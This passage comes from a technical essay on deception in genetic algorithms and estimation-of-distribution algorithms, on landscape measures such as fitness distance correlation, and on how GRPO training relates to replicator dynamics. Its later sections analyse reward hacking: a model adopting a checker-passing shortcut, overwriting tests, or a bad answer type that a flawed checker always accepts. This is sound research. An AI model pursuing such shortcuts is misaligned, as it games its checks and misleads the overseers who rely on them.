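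The intermediate rewards slowed the search, even though they were given for real progress. With them, a string with two adjacent blocks scored 32, while a string with one block elsewhere scored 8. Without them, the scores were 16 and 8. The larger advantage let the first pair of blocks take over within a few generations, often with many 0s in the other half of the string. Mitchell and colleagues tracked individual blocks and saw others become rarer as the pair spread, sometimes disappearing completely.

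Crossover still helped, since removing it raised the average from 590 generations to 1,022. To see how fast a genetic algorithm could be without hitchhiking, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest analysed an idealised version that identifies each useful block, stores it, and instantly combines it with the others. It would need about 700 evaluations on the simple function. This figure is a lower limit, and the idealised algorithm is impractical because it requires knowing in advance which blocks matter.

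### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a larger population, which slows drift and gives rare values more chances to survive. It helps much less against strong selection. Doubling a population from 256 to 512 roughly doubles the time drift takes to make it uniform, but adds only about one generation to the takeover time for tournaments of two. It also doubles the number of evaluations per generation. Sastry, Goldberg and Kendall describe the usual compromise between small populations, which may converge prematurely, and large ones, which waste computing time.

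Weaker selection gives crossover more time to combine useful pieces before one string takes over, but it also slows the search and gives drift more influence. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tried a 128-bit Royal Road with a population of 500 and much smaller differences in reward. The genetic algorithm now reached the second and third levels faster than the random-mutation climber, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither reached the fourth and final level within a million evaluations.

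Mutation can restore values that the whole population has lost. At a rate of 0.001 per bit, it restores a particular missing bit in about one string in a thousand per generation. It restores three particular bits at once in only one string in a billion, so it is little help when a group of bits is useful only as a whole. Mutation also damages good strings. *Evaluating the Seeding Genetic Algorithm* (Meadows, Riddle and colleagues) reports earlier tests in which mutation destroyed more than 99% of the useful blocks it discovered.

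Niching keeps different solutions from competing directly. One version, fitness sharing, divides a peak's score among the strings on it. With 90 strings and two peaks that score 10 and 8, the shared scores are equal when 50 strings are on the first peak and 40 on the second. Another version, crowding, makes each new string replace a similar one. The designer has to decide what counts as similar, and part of the population stays on inferior peaks. Crossing strings from different peaks can also produce useless hybrids. Novelty search goes further by rewarding candidates for being different from earlier ones.

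Subpopulations, often called islands, evolve separately and occasionally exchange strings. A string that takes over one island doesn't immediately eliminate the variants on the others, but each island is small, so it drifts faster. Goldberg and Deb also warn that exchanging strings doesn't help if crossover can't cut out the useful parts and join them together.

Adding variety to a population may not help if it is the wrong kind. Meadows and colleagues tested a method that scores a large random sample at the start, keeps a pool of above-average strings, and sometimes replaces a parent with one from the pool. On the Royal Road, the best settings reduced the average number of generations from 257 to 88, including the work of creating the pool. When they inserted new random strings instead, the search was slower than the standard algorithm and many runs failed. The population had lost particular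 blocks that it needed, and random strings rarely contained them.

The same method solved a problem made of twelve five-bit traps, on which the standard algorithm had failed in more than 15,000 runs. With an initial sample of at least 25,000 strings, every run succeeded. A random five-bit block has a one in 32 chance of being 11111, so the sample contains many correct blocks. For a 30-bit trap, the chance of drawing all ones would be about one in a billion.

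### Keeping probabilities instead of strings

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms replace the stored population with a probability model. They sample candidates from the model, score them, and change the model to make the better ones more likely. GRPO updates a language model's policy in much the same way, so in this respect it is closer to these algorithms than to an ordinary genetic algorithm.

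One of the simplest is the univariate marginal distribution algorithm, or UMDA. It stores the probability of a 1 at each position, starting at one half. In each iteration it samples λ strings, selects the best μ, and sets each probability to the share of selected strings that have a 1 at that position. It also keeps every probability between 1/n and 1 − 1/n, where n is now the length of the string, so that both 0 and 1 remain possible at every position. UMDA treats the positions as independent, whereas in a language model's policy the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it.

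UMDA can still converge prematurely. If a position has no effect on which strings UMDA selects, its probability drifts up and down through sampling error and may end up near one of its limits. A large μ slows this drift, as a large population does in a genetic algorithm.

### The dispute over DeceptiveLeadingBlocks

*On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (Lehre and Nguyen, 2019) introduces DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, a function designed to test whether the algorithm (UMDA) can cope with misleading scores. The function divides a string into pairs of bits and reads them from left to right. Each 11 scores 2 until the first pair that isn't 11. That pair scores 1 if it is 00 and 0 if it is 01 or 10, and the function ignores everything after it. For example, 11 11 00 10 scores 5 and 11 11 01 11 scores 4.

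Lehre and Nguyen call the function mildly deceptive because a search that changes one bit at a time has to pass through a lower score to get from 00 to 11. It isn't deceptive in the schema sense, because in every schema competition the schema with only 1s in its fixed positions has the highest average. In the pair that currently matters, for instance, a first bit of 0 averages 0.5 points, while a first bit of 1 averages at least 1.

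They proved that UMDA's expected running time is nevertheless exponential in μ, provided that μ is at least a constant times log n but grows more slowly than n, and that the algorithm selects more than 1.4% of its samples. Several simple evolutionary algorithms need only on the order of n³ evaluations. Lehre and Nguyen concluded that there are "inherent limitations of univariate EDAs against deception and epistasis". (EDAs are estimation-of-distribution algorithms, and epistasis means that the effect of one position depends on others.)

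The difficulty begins while UMDA is solving the pairs on the left. Those further right have no effect on selection, so their probabilities drift. Suppose UMDA selects the best fifth of its samples and, for simplicity, that every sample gets the finished pairs right. If both probabilities in the next pair have drifted down to 0.25, then 6.25% of samples have 11 there. UMDA selects all of them and fills the remaining places with 00s, so 31% of the selected samples have 11. The probabilities rise to 0.31, then to 0.49, and then to their upper limit.

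But if the probabilities have drifted down to 0.15, only 2.25% of samples contain the pair 11. These make up 11% of the selected strings, so the probabilities fall to 0.11, then 0.06, then 0.02. The landscape is the same in both cases. Once the probabilities reach their lower limit, UMDA has to sample many 11s in a single iteration to reverse the trend, and the expected wait for this grows exponentially with μ.

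Doerr and Krejca (2020), in *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis*, argued that Lehre and Nguyen had chosen too small a μ. If μ is at least of order n log n, and UMDA selects a small enough fraction of its samples, the probabilities for later pairs stay close to one half until UMDA reaches them. UMDA then solves the pairs one after another, and with high probability finds the optimum within about λn/2 evaluations. That can be as few as order n² log n, fewer than the order n³ that Doerr and Krejca proved necessary for a basic algorithm that mutates one string at a time.

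They also ran UMDA on strings of 300 bits with different values of μ, sampling 12μ strings in each iteration. They made 100 runs for each value and stopped any run that reached 270 million evaluations.

| Strings selected per iteration (μ) | Runs that found the optimum |
|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 | All, but each of these settings needed at least 10 million evaluations |
| 16 to 512 | None |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | Some at 1,024, almost all at 4,096 |
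| 5,134 (from a separate experiment) | All |

Very small values of μ work because the probabilities move in large steps, so a few lucky samples can correct a pair that has gone wrong. Intermediate values are large enough to make such a correction very unlikely, but too small to prevent drift. A researcher who tried only values from 16 to 512 would have seen UMDA fail every time, and might reasonably have concluded that the function was the cause.

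The two proofs are compatible because they cover different ranges of μ. Doerr and Krejca have the better argument about what they mean, because a larger sample removes the difficulty without changing the function or the type of model. But the larger sample takes a lot of computation, since selecting 5,134 strings per iteration meant sampling 61,608.

Later work also points to drift. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (Wang, Zheng and Doerr, 2021) proves that an algorithm that changes its probabilities only when the evidence is statistically significant can solve the function in O(n log n) evaluations. It also proves that the Metropolis algorithm, which changes one bit at a time and sometimes accepts a lower score, needs only O(n²) evaluations.

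A larger sample does not always overcome deception. Lehre and Nguyen mention earlier work in which UMDA became stuck on a series of five-bit traps because the average scores at individual positions favoured 0. On a long series of such traps, a larger sample would mostly give UMDA a more accurate estimate of these misleading averages.

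## Measuring landscapes in advance, and the limits of doing so

Before running a computationally demanding search, researchers would like to know whether the scores will mislead it. Exact schema averages take too much work to calculate, so researchers have proposed many measurements that require less. *A survey of techniques for characterising fitness landscapes* (Malan and Engelbrecht, 2013) describes 22 techniques.

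### Fitness distance correlation

The best-known attempt to put difficulty into one number is fitness distance correlation, or FDC, which Jones and Forrest (1995) introduced in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*. The idea came from older search methods in artificial intelligence, which use a heuristic function to estimate how far each state is from the goal. An ideal score would work the same way, rising steadily with every step towards the best solution. FDC is the correlation between scores and distances:

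r = covariance of score and distance / (standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of distances)

The distance is to the nearest global optimum. For bit strings, it is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ. If the score is the number of 1s, every step towards the optimum adds one point, so r is −1.

When higher scores are better, an r of −0.15 or lower means the problem should be straightforward, and an r of 0.15 or higher means it is misleading. Values in between are inconclusive, so Jones and Forrest then plot score against distance and expect the problem to be difficult if the plot shows no pattern.

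For the three-bit trap, the calculation starts from these values.

| Strings | Score | Distance from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1.0 | 0 |

Over all eight strings, the mean score is 0.406 and the mean distance is 1.5. The mean of score times distance is 0.675, so the covariance is 0.675 − 0.609 = 0.066. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations, 0.370 and 0.866, gives an r of about +0.20, which is misleading under the thresholds. With the change of code that made the trap fully easy, r becomes −0.85.

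When there is only one optimum, the covariance depends only on the average scores at single positions, because the Hamming distance counts the wrong positions. In the trap, 0 scores 0.0875 higher than 1 on average at every position, which is enough to make r positive. Effects of pairs and larger groups of positions change r only by adding to the spread of the scores.

FDC can be computed only when the best solution is known. Malan and Engelbrecht note that, of the techniques they survey, only the four that measure deception have this requirement. They suggest measuring distances from the best candidate in a sample instead, and interpreting the result as how easily a search can find better solutions. In *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis*, Ombaso, Bosman and colleagues (2026) present a software toolbox that includes FDC, and warn that different sampling methods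 can give different pictures of the same problem.

For the trap, suppose the sample contains every string except 111. The best candidate is then 000, and the score falls by exactly 0.45 with each step away from it. This gives a correlation of −1, the same as for the easiest possible problem. The correlation correctly reflects how easy it is to reach 000, but it does not show that the search will be misled.

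### Measures that do not need the best solution

The other main measures need less information. This table shows what each requires and its exact value for one three-bit trap and for ten such traps side by side.

| Measure | What it needs | One trap | Ten traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDC | Scores, distances and the best solution | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Autocorrelation after one step | Scores along a random walk between neighbours | −0.47 | +0.85 |
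| Epistasis variance, as a share of all variance | Scores and the code | 96% | 96% |
| Evolvability, as the share of moves that improve the score | Scores and a rule for making moves | 50% | 50% |
| Number of nodes in the local optima network | Scores, a rule for climbing and a rule for leaving a peak | 2 | 1,024 |

Autocorrelation measures how similar the scores are at different points on a random walk. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) gives the standard formula for points k steps apart:

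ρ(k) = average of (score now − mean) × (score k steps later − mean) / variance of scores

A value near 1 indicates a smooth landscape, and a value near 0 indicates a rugged one. For software configuration, *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026) treats 0.5 and above as fairly smooth and 0.2 and below as highly rugged. The usual method assumes that a walk has the same statistics wherever it starts.

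By these cut-offs, a landscape of ten traps is smooth, because each step changes only one of the ten blocks. Every block is as deceptive as before, but autocorrelation doesn't detect this because it measures only how abruptly scores change, not whether rising scores lead towards the optimum.

Epistasis variance, which Davidor introduced in 1991, measures how much the positions depend on each other. It is calculated by predicting each string's score from the single-position averages and measuring the errors. These errors are the part of the Walsh analysis that remains after the first set of corrections. In the trap they account for 96% of the variance, so the positions clearly interact, but the figure doesn't show whether their interactions help or mislead a search. Calculating epistasis variance exactly also requires the score of every string.

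Evolvability is a search's ability to produce better candidates than it already has. One way to measure it is to take a sample of candidates, find the share of each one's neighbours that score higher, and average these shares. This measure can make a deceptive landscape look encouraging. In the trap, 12 of the 24 possible single-bit moves improve the score, but nine of those 12 lead away from 111.

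A local optima network reduces the landscape to its peaks. Each local optimum is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if the search can get from one to the other. Researchers can list every optimum in small problems but have to sample them in larger ones.

Suppose a hill-climber always makes the best single flip and, when it gets stuck, flips two random bits, climbs again, and keeps the result if it is better. On the ten traps, both random flips will sometimes land in the same 000 block. That block then has two 1s, so the best next flip completes 111 and raises the total score by 0.1 overall. Every inferior peak therefore has an edge to a better one, and this method should solve the problem easily. FDC still classes the landscape as misleading because it does not account for the two-bit jumps.

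### What FDC got right

FDC began with an impressive record. Jones and Forrest reported that it correctly classified easy deceptive problems as easy and difficult non-deceptive ones as difficult, which the definition of deception could not do. It also indicated when Gray coding would work better than ordinary binary. (In a Gray code, consecutive numbers differ by one bit, whereas 3 and 4 are 011 and 100 in binary.)

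Their results also fitted the surprising results on the Tanese and Royal Road functions. For the simplest Royal Road function, the formula gives r = −0.18, only just in the straightforward range. Adding the intermediate rewards changes r by less than 0.01, because almost no random string earns them. This fits the finding that the extra rewards did not help, but FDC did not predict that they would slow the search down.

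In *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), the dissertation behind this work, Jones called fitness distance correlation (FDC) "a remarkably reliable indicator", even though it "incorporates no knowledge of the operation of a genetic algorithm". Jones found this both encouraging and alarming, and suggested that distances based on the operators the search uses might be better.

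### An easy function with no correlation

Altenberg (1997) took up that suggestion in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* and built a function on which the ordinary version fails. Its score depends on the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string. If L is the string's length and d is the number of 0s, the score is

max(0, 1 − switches / average switches), where the average is 2d(L − d)/L

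The average covers strings with the same number of 0s. For example, 11110000 has one switch, and eight-bit strings with four 0s have four on average, so 11110000 scores 0.75. The optimum is all 1s, which scores 1. Altenberg made all 0s score slightly less so that there would be only one optimum.

Apart from that adjustment, flipping every bit leaves the score unchanged. Each string near the optimum has a counterpart with the same score that is equally close to the optimum's exact opposite, so the correlation between score and distance from the optimum is practically zero. Altenberg also saw no useful pattern in the plot of score against distance, so FDC would class the problem as difficult.

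Altenberg ran a genetic algorithm with single-point crossover and no mutation, 200 times for each string length.

| Length in bits | Runs that found the optimum | Mean evaluations in successful runs | Share of all strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 56,300 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 93% | 164,000 | 0.004% |
| 50 | 41% | About 1,000,000 | 0.0000001% |

"Easy" here means easy compared with random search. Most of the 50-bit runs failed, which Altenberg attributed to premature convergence. Even so, finding the optimum after evaluating a billionth of the search space shows that the scores were guiding the algorithm.

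Crossover can produce the optimum, 11111111, in one step by cutting 11110000 and 00001111 in the middle and swapping their tails, although each parent is four bits away from it. A search that flips one bit at a time has to go from 11110000 through 11111000, 11111100 and 11111110, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.73, 0.67 and 0.43 before rising to 1 at the optimum. With mutation alone, Altenberg's algorithm usually found the half-and-half strings but never the optimum.

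The same scores therefore make a problem easy for one operator and very hard for another. A measure that ignores the operator gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Distance should reflect the steps the search can take.

Altenberg found a clearly negative correlation when he used the number of switches, a rough count of the crossovers needed, as the distance. Another version also gave the right prediction. It started from the optimum and its complement, crossed strings repeatedly, and used the generation in which a string appeared as its distance. But Altenberg had designed the function around crossover distance, so these successes are weaker evidence than a correct prediction on an unfamiliar problem would be.

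Such a distance can also be hard to define. The number of crossover steps from a string to the optimum depends on the population as well as the string, because each crossover needs a suitable partner. Under uniform crossover, which takes each bit from either parent, any string could produce the optimum in one step if paired with its complement, so every string would be equally close.

Altenberg also found that evolvability predicted the results for both operators. However, the measurements came from runs of the genetic algorithm, so they took as much computation as the search they were meant to predict. High evolvability also doesn't guarantee fast progress. On "long path" problems, improvements are always available, but following them step by step takes an extremely long time. In his work on evolution strategies, Rechenberg found that progress was often fastest when about one mutation in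 five was an improvement. Smaller mutations succeed more often but gain less each time.

### An easy function that looks misleading

Altenberg left open whether a problem with a strongly positive correlation could be easy. A year later, *Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions* (Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith, 1998) showed that it could. According to FDC, the paper's functions were highly misleading, but a genetic algorithm and a simple hill-climber both easily optimised every function tested.

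*On Classifications of Fitness Functions* (Jansen, 1999) gives an example in which strings made of 1s followed by 0s, including all 0s and all 1s, form a ridge. A string of length n scores n + 1 plus its number of 1s if it is on the ridge, and n minus its number of 1s if it is not. With four bits, the strings on the ridge are 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, which score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Off the ridge, 0100 scores 3 and 0111 scores 1.

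A hill-climber that starts away from the ridge removes 1s until it reaches the ridge, then follows it to the optimum. But almost all strings are off the ridge, where the score equals the distance from the optimum, so the correlation between score and distance is +0.74 for ten bits and +0.999 for twenty. Jansen mistakenly calls this correlation very small, but the correct value makes the counterexample stronger.

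Altenberg's lesson about operators doesn't solve this problem, because Hamming distance is already the right distance for a search that flips one bit at a time. FDC weights every string equally, but the successful search spends much of its time on a tiny, very unusual set. With twenty bits, the ridge contains 21 of about a million strings.

Plotting the scores against distance doesn't help much either. Quick and colleagues note that many functions have the same plot as a ridge function, and that most of them are not easy. The plot shows that one string at each distance has a high score, but not whether those strings are neighbours. For ten-bit strings chosen at random, one at each distance, the chance of a connected ridge is about one in nine billion.

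### Identical values and unreliable samples

Jansen's counterexample to epistasis variance is simpler. One function gives a score of 1 to the string of all 0s and the string of all 1s, and 0 to every other string. A second function swaps these scores. Maximizing the first is almost as hard as finding one particular string by guessing, while nearly every string maximizes the second. Swapping the scores changes the sign of every error in the additive prediction but not its size, so both functions have the same epistasis variance.

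FDC does distinguish this pair. With twenty bits, it is about −0.01 for the hard function and exactly −1 for the easy one. So when one measure fails, another may still work, although each has its own counterexamples.

These values are exact, but in practice researchers have to estimate them from samples. Naudts and Kallel (2000), in *A comparison of predictive measures of problem difficulty in evolutionary algorithms*, tested such estimates on easy and hard functions and found that they could be "completely unreliable" and unrelated to how quickly or how well genetic algorithms converged.

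A single string can change the FDC substantially. In Grefenstette's hard but non-deceptive problem, the score is 2,048 at x = 0 and x² everywhere else. With ten bits, the exact FDC is about −0.10, which is inconclusive. A large sample that happened to miss the optimum would give about +0.53. That value correctly predicts that the population will move away from zero, but only because the sample missed the same string that the population is likely to miss.

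FDC depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Raising the optimum of the three-bit trap from 1 to 10 changes its FDC from +0.20 to −0.58, but tournament selection would behave as before because it uses only the order. Naudts and Kallel constructed a measure that does not change under this kind of rescaling.

### Why no general predictor can be efficient

Jansen gives a simple reason why no measure based only on sampled scores can avoid all these counterexamples. Consider two functions, one that scores every string 0 and another that does the same except for a single hidden string, which it scores 1. Any answer is optimal for the first, while the second is as hard as a problem can be. Samples from the two functions look identical unless they include the hidden string, and a million random samples of 50-bit strings have about a one in a billion chance of including it.

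A predictor might do better if it could read the function's definition instead of only sampling scores. He, Reeves, Witt and Yao (2007) studied difficulty measures more generally in *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization*. According to Malan and Engelbrecht, the paper proves that no general measure can predict difficulty in polynomial time unless P = NP or BPP = NP. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. BPP is like P but allows random choices and a small chance of error. Most computer scientists expect both equalities to be false.

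The link to NP comes from turning a hard yes-or-no question into a question about difficulty. The yes-or-no question is whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula with n true-or-false variables true. This is a standard NP-complete problem, so an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

Now build a search problem from the formula:

1. Each candidate has n bits for the variables and another n bits of padding.
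2. Its score is normally the total number of 1s.
3. If the first half makes the formula true and the padding is all 0s, the score is instead 2n + 1.

If no assignment makes the formula true, the special score never occurs and the problem is just to maximise the number of 1s, which a hill-climber does easily. If some assignment makes it true, the optimum has all 0s in its padding, where the ordinary score rewards 1s. A hill-climber that flips one bit at a time will almost always get stuck at all 1s.

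A predictor that could always tell these cases apart would also reveal whether the formula can be true. If it ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP. If such a predictor were randomised and had a small chance of error, the same problem would be in BPP. The scores are easy to calculate, so the difficulty is in predicting how the search will behave given those scores.

Restricting the question to one search algorithm doesn't necessarily make it easier. Jansen cites a proof that predicting which local optimum a local search will reach can be PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder than NP-complete.

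However, these are worst-case results about very broad classes of problem, and a predictor can succeed on a narrower class. Jansen gives the example of linear functions, in which each bit adds its own amount regardless of the others. Simple evolutionary algorithms solve these efficiently. Narrowing the class to functions with only one peak is not enough, because they vary greatly in difficulty. Naudts and Kallel found that even problems in which each position interacts only with the next one differ extremely in difficulty for a genetic algorithm, although a method that exploits this structure can solve them all efficiently.

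Sampling also works better when easy and hard problems differ in many places. If two functions disagree on 1% of strings, 500 random samples have a 99% chance of finding a disagreement. A predictor that is right about most problems people actually have could be useful even if someone can construct an exception. The 2007 proof rules out an efficient measure that works for everything, so any claim to predict difficulty should specify which problems and which search method it covers.

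### Searches that use a language model

*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to an evolutionary search in which a language model reads existing algorithms and writes new ones. The study covers six models and six tasks, including packing bins, planning delivery routes and fitting a curve to bacterial growth. Each run kept a population of 20 and evaluated up to 2,000 algorithms.

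Programs have no obvious equivalent of Hamming distance, so Liu and colleagues treated two algorithms as neighbours if the model had generated one from the other. This follows Altenberg's advice to base the landscape on the moves the search makes. They then drew each run as a graph and compared the graphs on measures such as the number of connections per algorithm.

They described the landscapes as rugged, with many local optima and no overall funnel towards one region. On the heuristic design tasks, about 80% of algorithms scored in the best fifth of the range. In curve fitting, by contrast, 98% of candidates were far from the best, because small changes to a formula often greatly changed its accuracy.

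The models also produced different graphs on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short route through a set of cities. Algorithms had an average of 4.8 connections with Qwen-Turbo and 2.2 with DeepSeek-Chat, close to the average of two in a simple family tree. Liu and colleagues interpreted sparse graphs as a sign of broader exploration. But without a measure of distance between programs, a sparse graph doesn't show that new programs differed more from their parents.

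This study did not calculate FDC or random-walk autocorrelation. Its graphs contain only the algorithms the search produced, so they describe a run after it has happened. Malan and Engelbrecht would call such measures retrospective and excluded them from their survey for that reason.

*SAGE* (2026) estimated autocorrelation for a search that improves the prompts given to a language model. It compared the accuracy of prompts at different distances, using between 58 and 96 prompts for each of three tasks. The standard formula gave spurious negative values because the prompts formed clusters that used different strategies and had different average accuracies. *SAGE* therefore fitted a curve that declines with distance and cannot be negative. On one task, the accuracies of prompts stayed correlated over distances about 3.6 times as large as on the other two. However, the sample included only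 prompts good enough to enter the search's pool, so it provides little information about the rest of the landscape.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

Both of these searches keep the model's weights fixed, whereas reinforcement learning changes them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of FDC or random-walk autocorrelation, or a local optima network, for language model reinforcement learning.

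The closest measurement is a form of evolvability. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to all the weights of a trained model and measured how often its accuracy on a task improved by at least a chosen margin. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Such changes rarely improved the small models by that margin, but improved the large ones much more often. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others.

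As a practical test, they tried thousands of random changes to a model, kept the 50 best versions, and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat GRPO and other training methods for the same amount of training computation, though it needs far more computation to answer questions. Some of the gain came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

These results suggest that large pretrained models have many improvements close to their current weights. But the measurement used random changes to the weights, while GRPO chooses its updates according to the rewards of sampled rollouts. By Altenberg's argument, the density of improvements under one operator may be a poor guide to the density under another. The measurement would also count a shortcut as an improvement if it raised the score.

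*Magistral* (2025) mapped reward and answer length around the final weights of a model trained with reinforcement learning. In one direction, both increased until the answers began to reach the length limit. The map covers a single plane, chosen using the path training had already taken, so it could not have been used to predict that path.

A theorem in *Helix* (2026) shows that, on a reward landscape with two peaks, GRPO will settle on the lower one if training starts close enough to that peak, the peaks are far enough apart, and the lower peak is not too weak. *Helix* assumes this landscape and argues that many scientific problems resemble it, but doesn't measure the landscape of any of them.

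Calculating fitness distance correlation (FDC) for a training run would require a sample of policies, with enough rollouts from each to estimate its average reward. It would also require a distance measure that reflects how training moves from one policy to another. FDC uses each policy's distance to the best policy, which is usually unknown, though the designers of a small experiment could build in both a shortcut and an intended solution.

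They would still have to decide which solution to measure from. If overwriting the tests earns the same reward as repairing the program, both are global optima, and standard FDC uses the distance to whichever is nearer. Raising the fitness of 000 in the three-bit trap from 0.9 to 1.0 also creates two global optima. The correlation changes from +0.20 to −0.86, so the problem now looks easy, and it is easy if the only goal is a high score. Measured from 111 alone, the correlation is +0.25, which correctly indicates that the search is likely to end up somewhere else.

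## Theory: how far reward training follows the equations of selection

GRPO and genetic algorithms both make above-average candidates more common, but a theorem about one applies to the other only where the mathematics is the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes three strengths of correspondence between game theory and reinforcement learning: two names for one object, a theorem that turns one problem into another without changing its solutions, and a similarity of form that can fail. The same distinction is useful for comparing reward training with selection. One equation from evolutionary biology holds exactly for every training step, another holds for an idealised kind of training, and much of the rest is only a similarity of form.

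### The replicator equation

Suppose a model answers a prompt by choosing one of a few strategies, each with a fixed average reward. Every strategy has a number called a logit, written z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p = e^z / (sum of e^z over all strategies)

Training changes the logits. If they change at some rate, differentiating the softmax gives

growth rate of p, relative to p = (rate of change of its z) − (average rate of change over all strategies)

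where the average weights each strategy by its probability. A strategy becomes more common only if its logit rises faster than this average.

The remaining question is how fast each logit rises, which depends on the update rule. The natural gradient is a rule that looks for the most reward per unit of change in the policy. Let A be a strategy's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation), and let δ be a small change in its logit. Then, to a good approximation:

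gain in average reward = sum of p × A × δ

change in the policy = ½ × sum of p × (δ − average δ)²

The second line approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Now choose the δ values that maximise the gain minus 1/η times the change, where η is the learning rate. Both expressions contain p, so it cancels, leaving δ − average δ = η × A. Each logit rises in proportion to its strategy's advantage, however rare the strategy is. Putting this into the growth formula, and measuring time so that η disappears, gives

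dp/dt = p × (r − R)

where r is the strategy's reward and R is the policy's average reward. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competition between types that reproduce at different rates. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) makes the same connection and gives the version for separate steps, in which each step multiplies every probability by e^r and rescales them to add up to 1.

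In the equation's solution, the ratio of two strategies' probabilities changes by a factor of e^(difference in reward × time), regardless of the other strategies.

In one example, a model starts with a 0.2 probability of using a shortcut that passes the checker 70% of the time, a 0.001 probability of using a sound method that always passes, and a 0.799 probability of making an attempt that always fails. The sound method is initially 200 times rarer than the shortcut, but the ratio of its probability to the shortcut's grows by a factor of e^0.3 per time unit. The two are therefore equally likely after ln 200 / 0.3, or about 17.7, time units.

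| Time | Failing attempts | Shortcut | Sound method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 90.6% | 9.1% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 2.4% | 97.6% |

The shortcut peaks at about 94% after 7.5 units. At that point the run appears to have settled on the shortcut, although the sound method has been growing faster in relative terms from the beginning.

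### Plain gradient ascent is much slower

Most language model training doesn't use the natural gradient. Plain gradient ascent measures the size of a step by the change in the logits, not by the change in the policy, so the factor p no longer cancels:

dz/dt = p × (r − R)

At the start of the example, the average reward is 0.141. The sound method's advantage is 0.859, larger than the shortcut's 0.559. But the sound method's logit rises at 0.001 × 0.859 = 0.0009 per unit, while the shortcut's rises at 0.2 × 0.559 = 0.11, which is 130 times as fast.

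As a result, the sound method's probability first rises to about 0.13%, because the falling logit of the failing attempts frees probability for everything else. It then falls to about 0.002% as the shortcut takes over. By hand calculation, the sound method would overtake the shortcut after roughly 200,000 time units at the same learning rate, instead of 17.7. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would speed this up only about twofold, since pass-or-fail rewards keep varying as long as the shortcut fails 30% of the time.

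*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example with three actions, which earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, exact gradient ascent is close to the best policy after 100 updates. If the rewards stay the same but the best action starts at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

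They also proved that plain gradient ascent with exact gradients always reaches the best action eventually. After t updates, the shortfall in average reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run. This guarantee can be very weak. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so if c is 0.001, the bound is useless for the first million updates. Mei, Xiao and others proved in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020) that sensitivity to the starting point is unavoidable when gradient ascent optimises an average reward through a softmax, and proposed a different function for turning logits into probabilities.

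In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive that ordinary GRPO has the extra dependence on probability that makes rare strategies grow slowly, while a version that penalises each step's KL divergence from the current policy follows the replicator equation. Clipping does not change either result if the steps are small.

One reason not to train with the replicator version is that a real update has to estimate the advantages from sampled rollouts. A strategy with a probability of 0.001 appears on average once in a thousand rollouts, so each appearance must be weighted by 1,000 for the strategy's logit to rise by its full advantage on average. The plain update needs no such weighting because its factor of p comes from how often the strategy is sampled. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that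 the replicator-style update has higher variance as a result. It learns quickly from rare successes, but it also changes the policy too much after rare flukes.

### When the better strategy always wins

Under either rule, if the rewards are fixed and the updates are exact, the probability of the strategy with the highest reward eventually rises towards 1, however rare it is at first. If several strategies tie for the highest reward, they share that total. The landscape of policies over a fixed list of strategies therefore has no inferior peak where the search can get trapped permanently, so it has no deceptive attractor like the one in the three-bit trap.

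Errors in the checker do not necessarily change this. Rad and colleagues analyse a checker that wrongly accepts some bad answers and wrongly rejects some good ones. As long as good answers are more likely to pass than bad ones, the probability of a bad answer still shrinks to zero, only more slowly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Its accuracy rose when good answers were more likely to pass and fell when bad ones were, as the theory predicts. But the calculation gives all bad answers the same chance of passing. If a checker accepts 95% of good answers and 1% of bad ones overall, but always accepts one rare type of bad answer, that type has the highest average reward and, by the same mathematics, will come to dominate.

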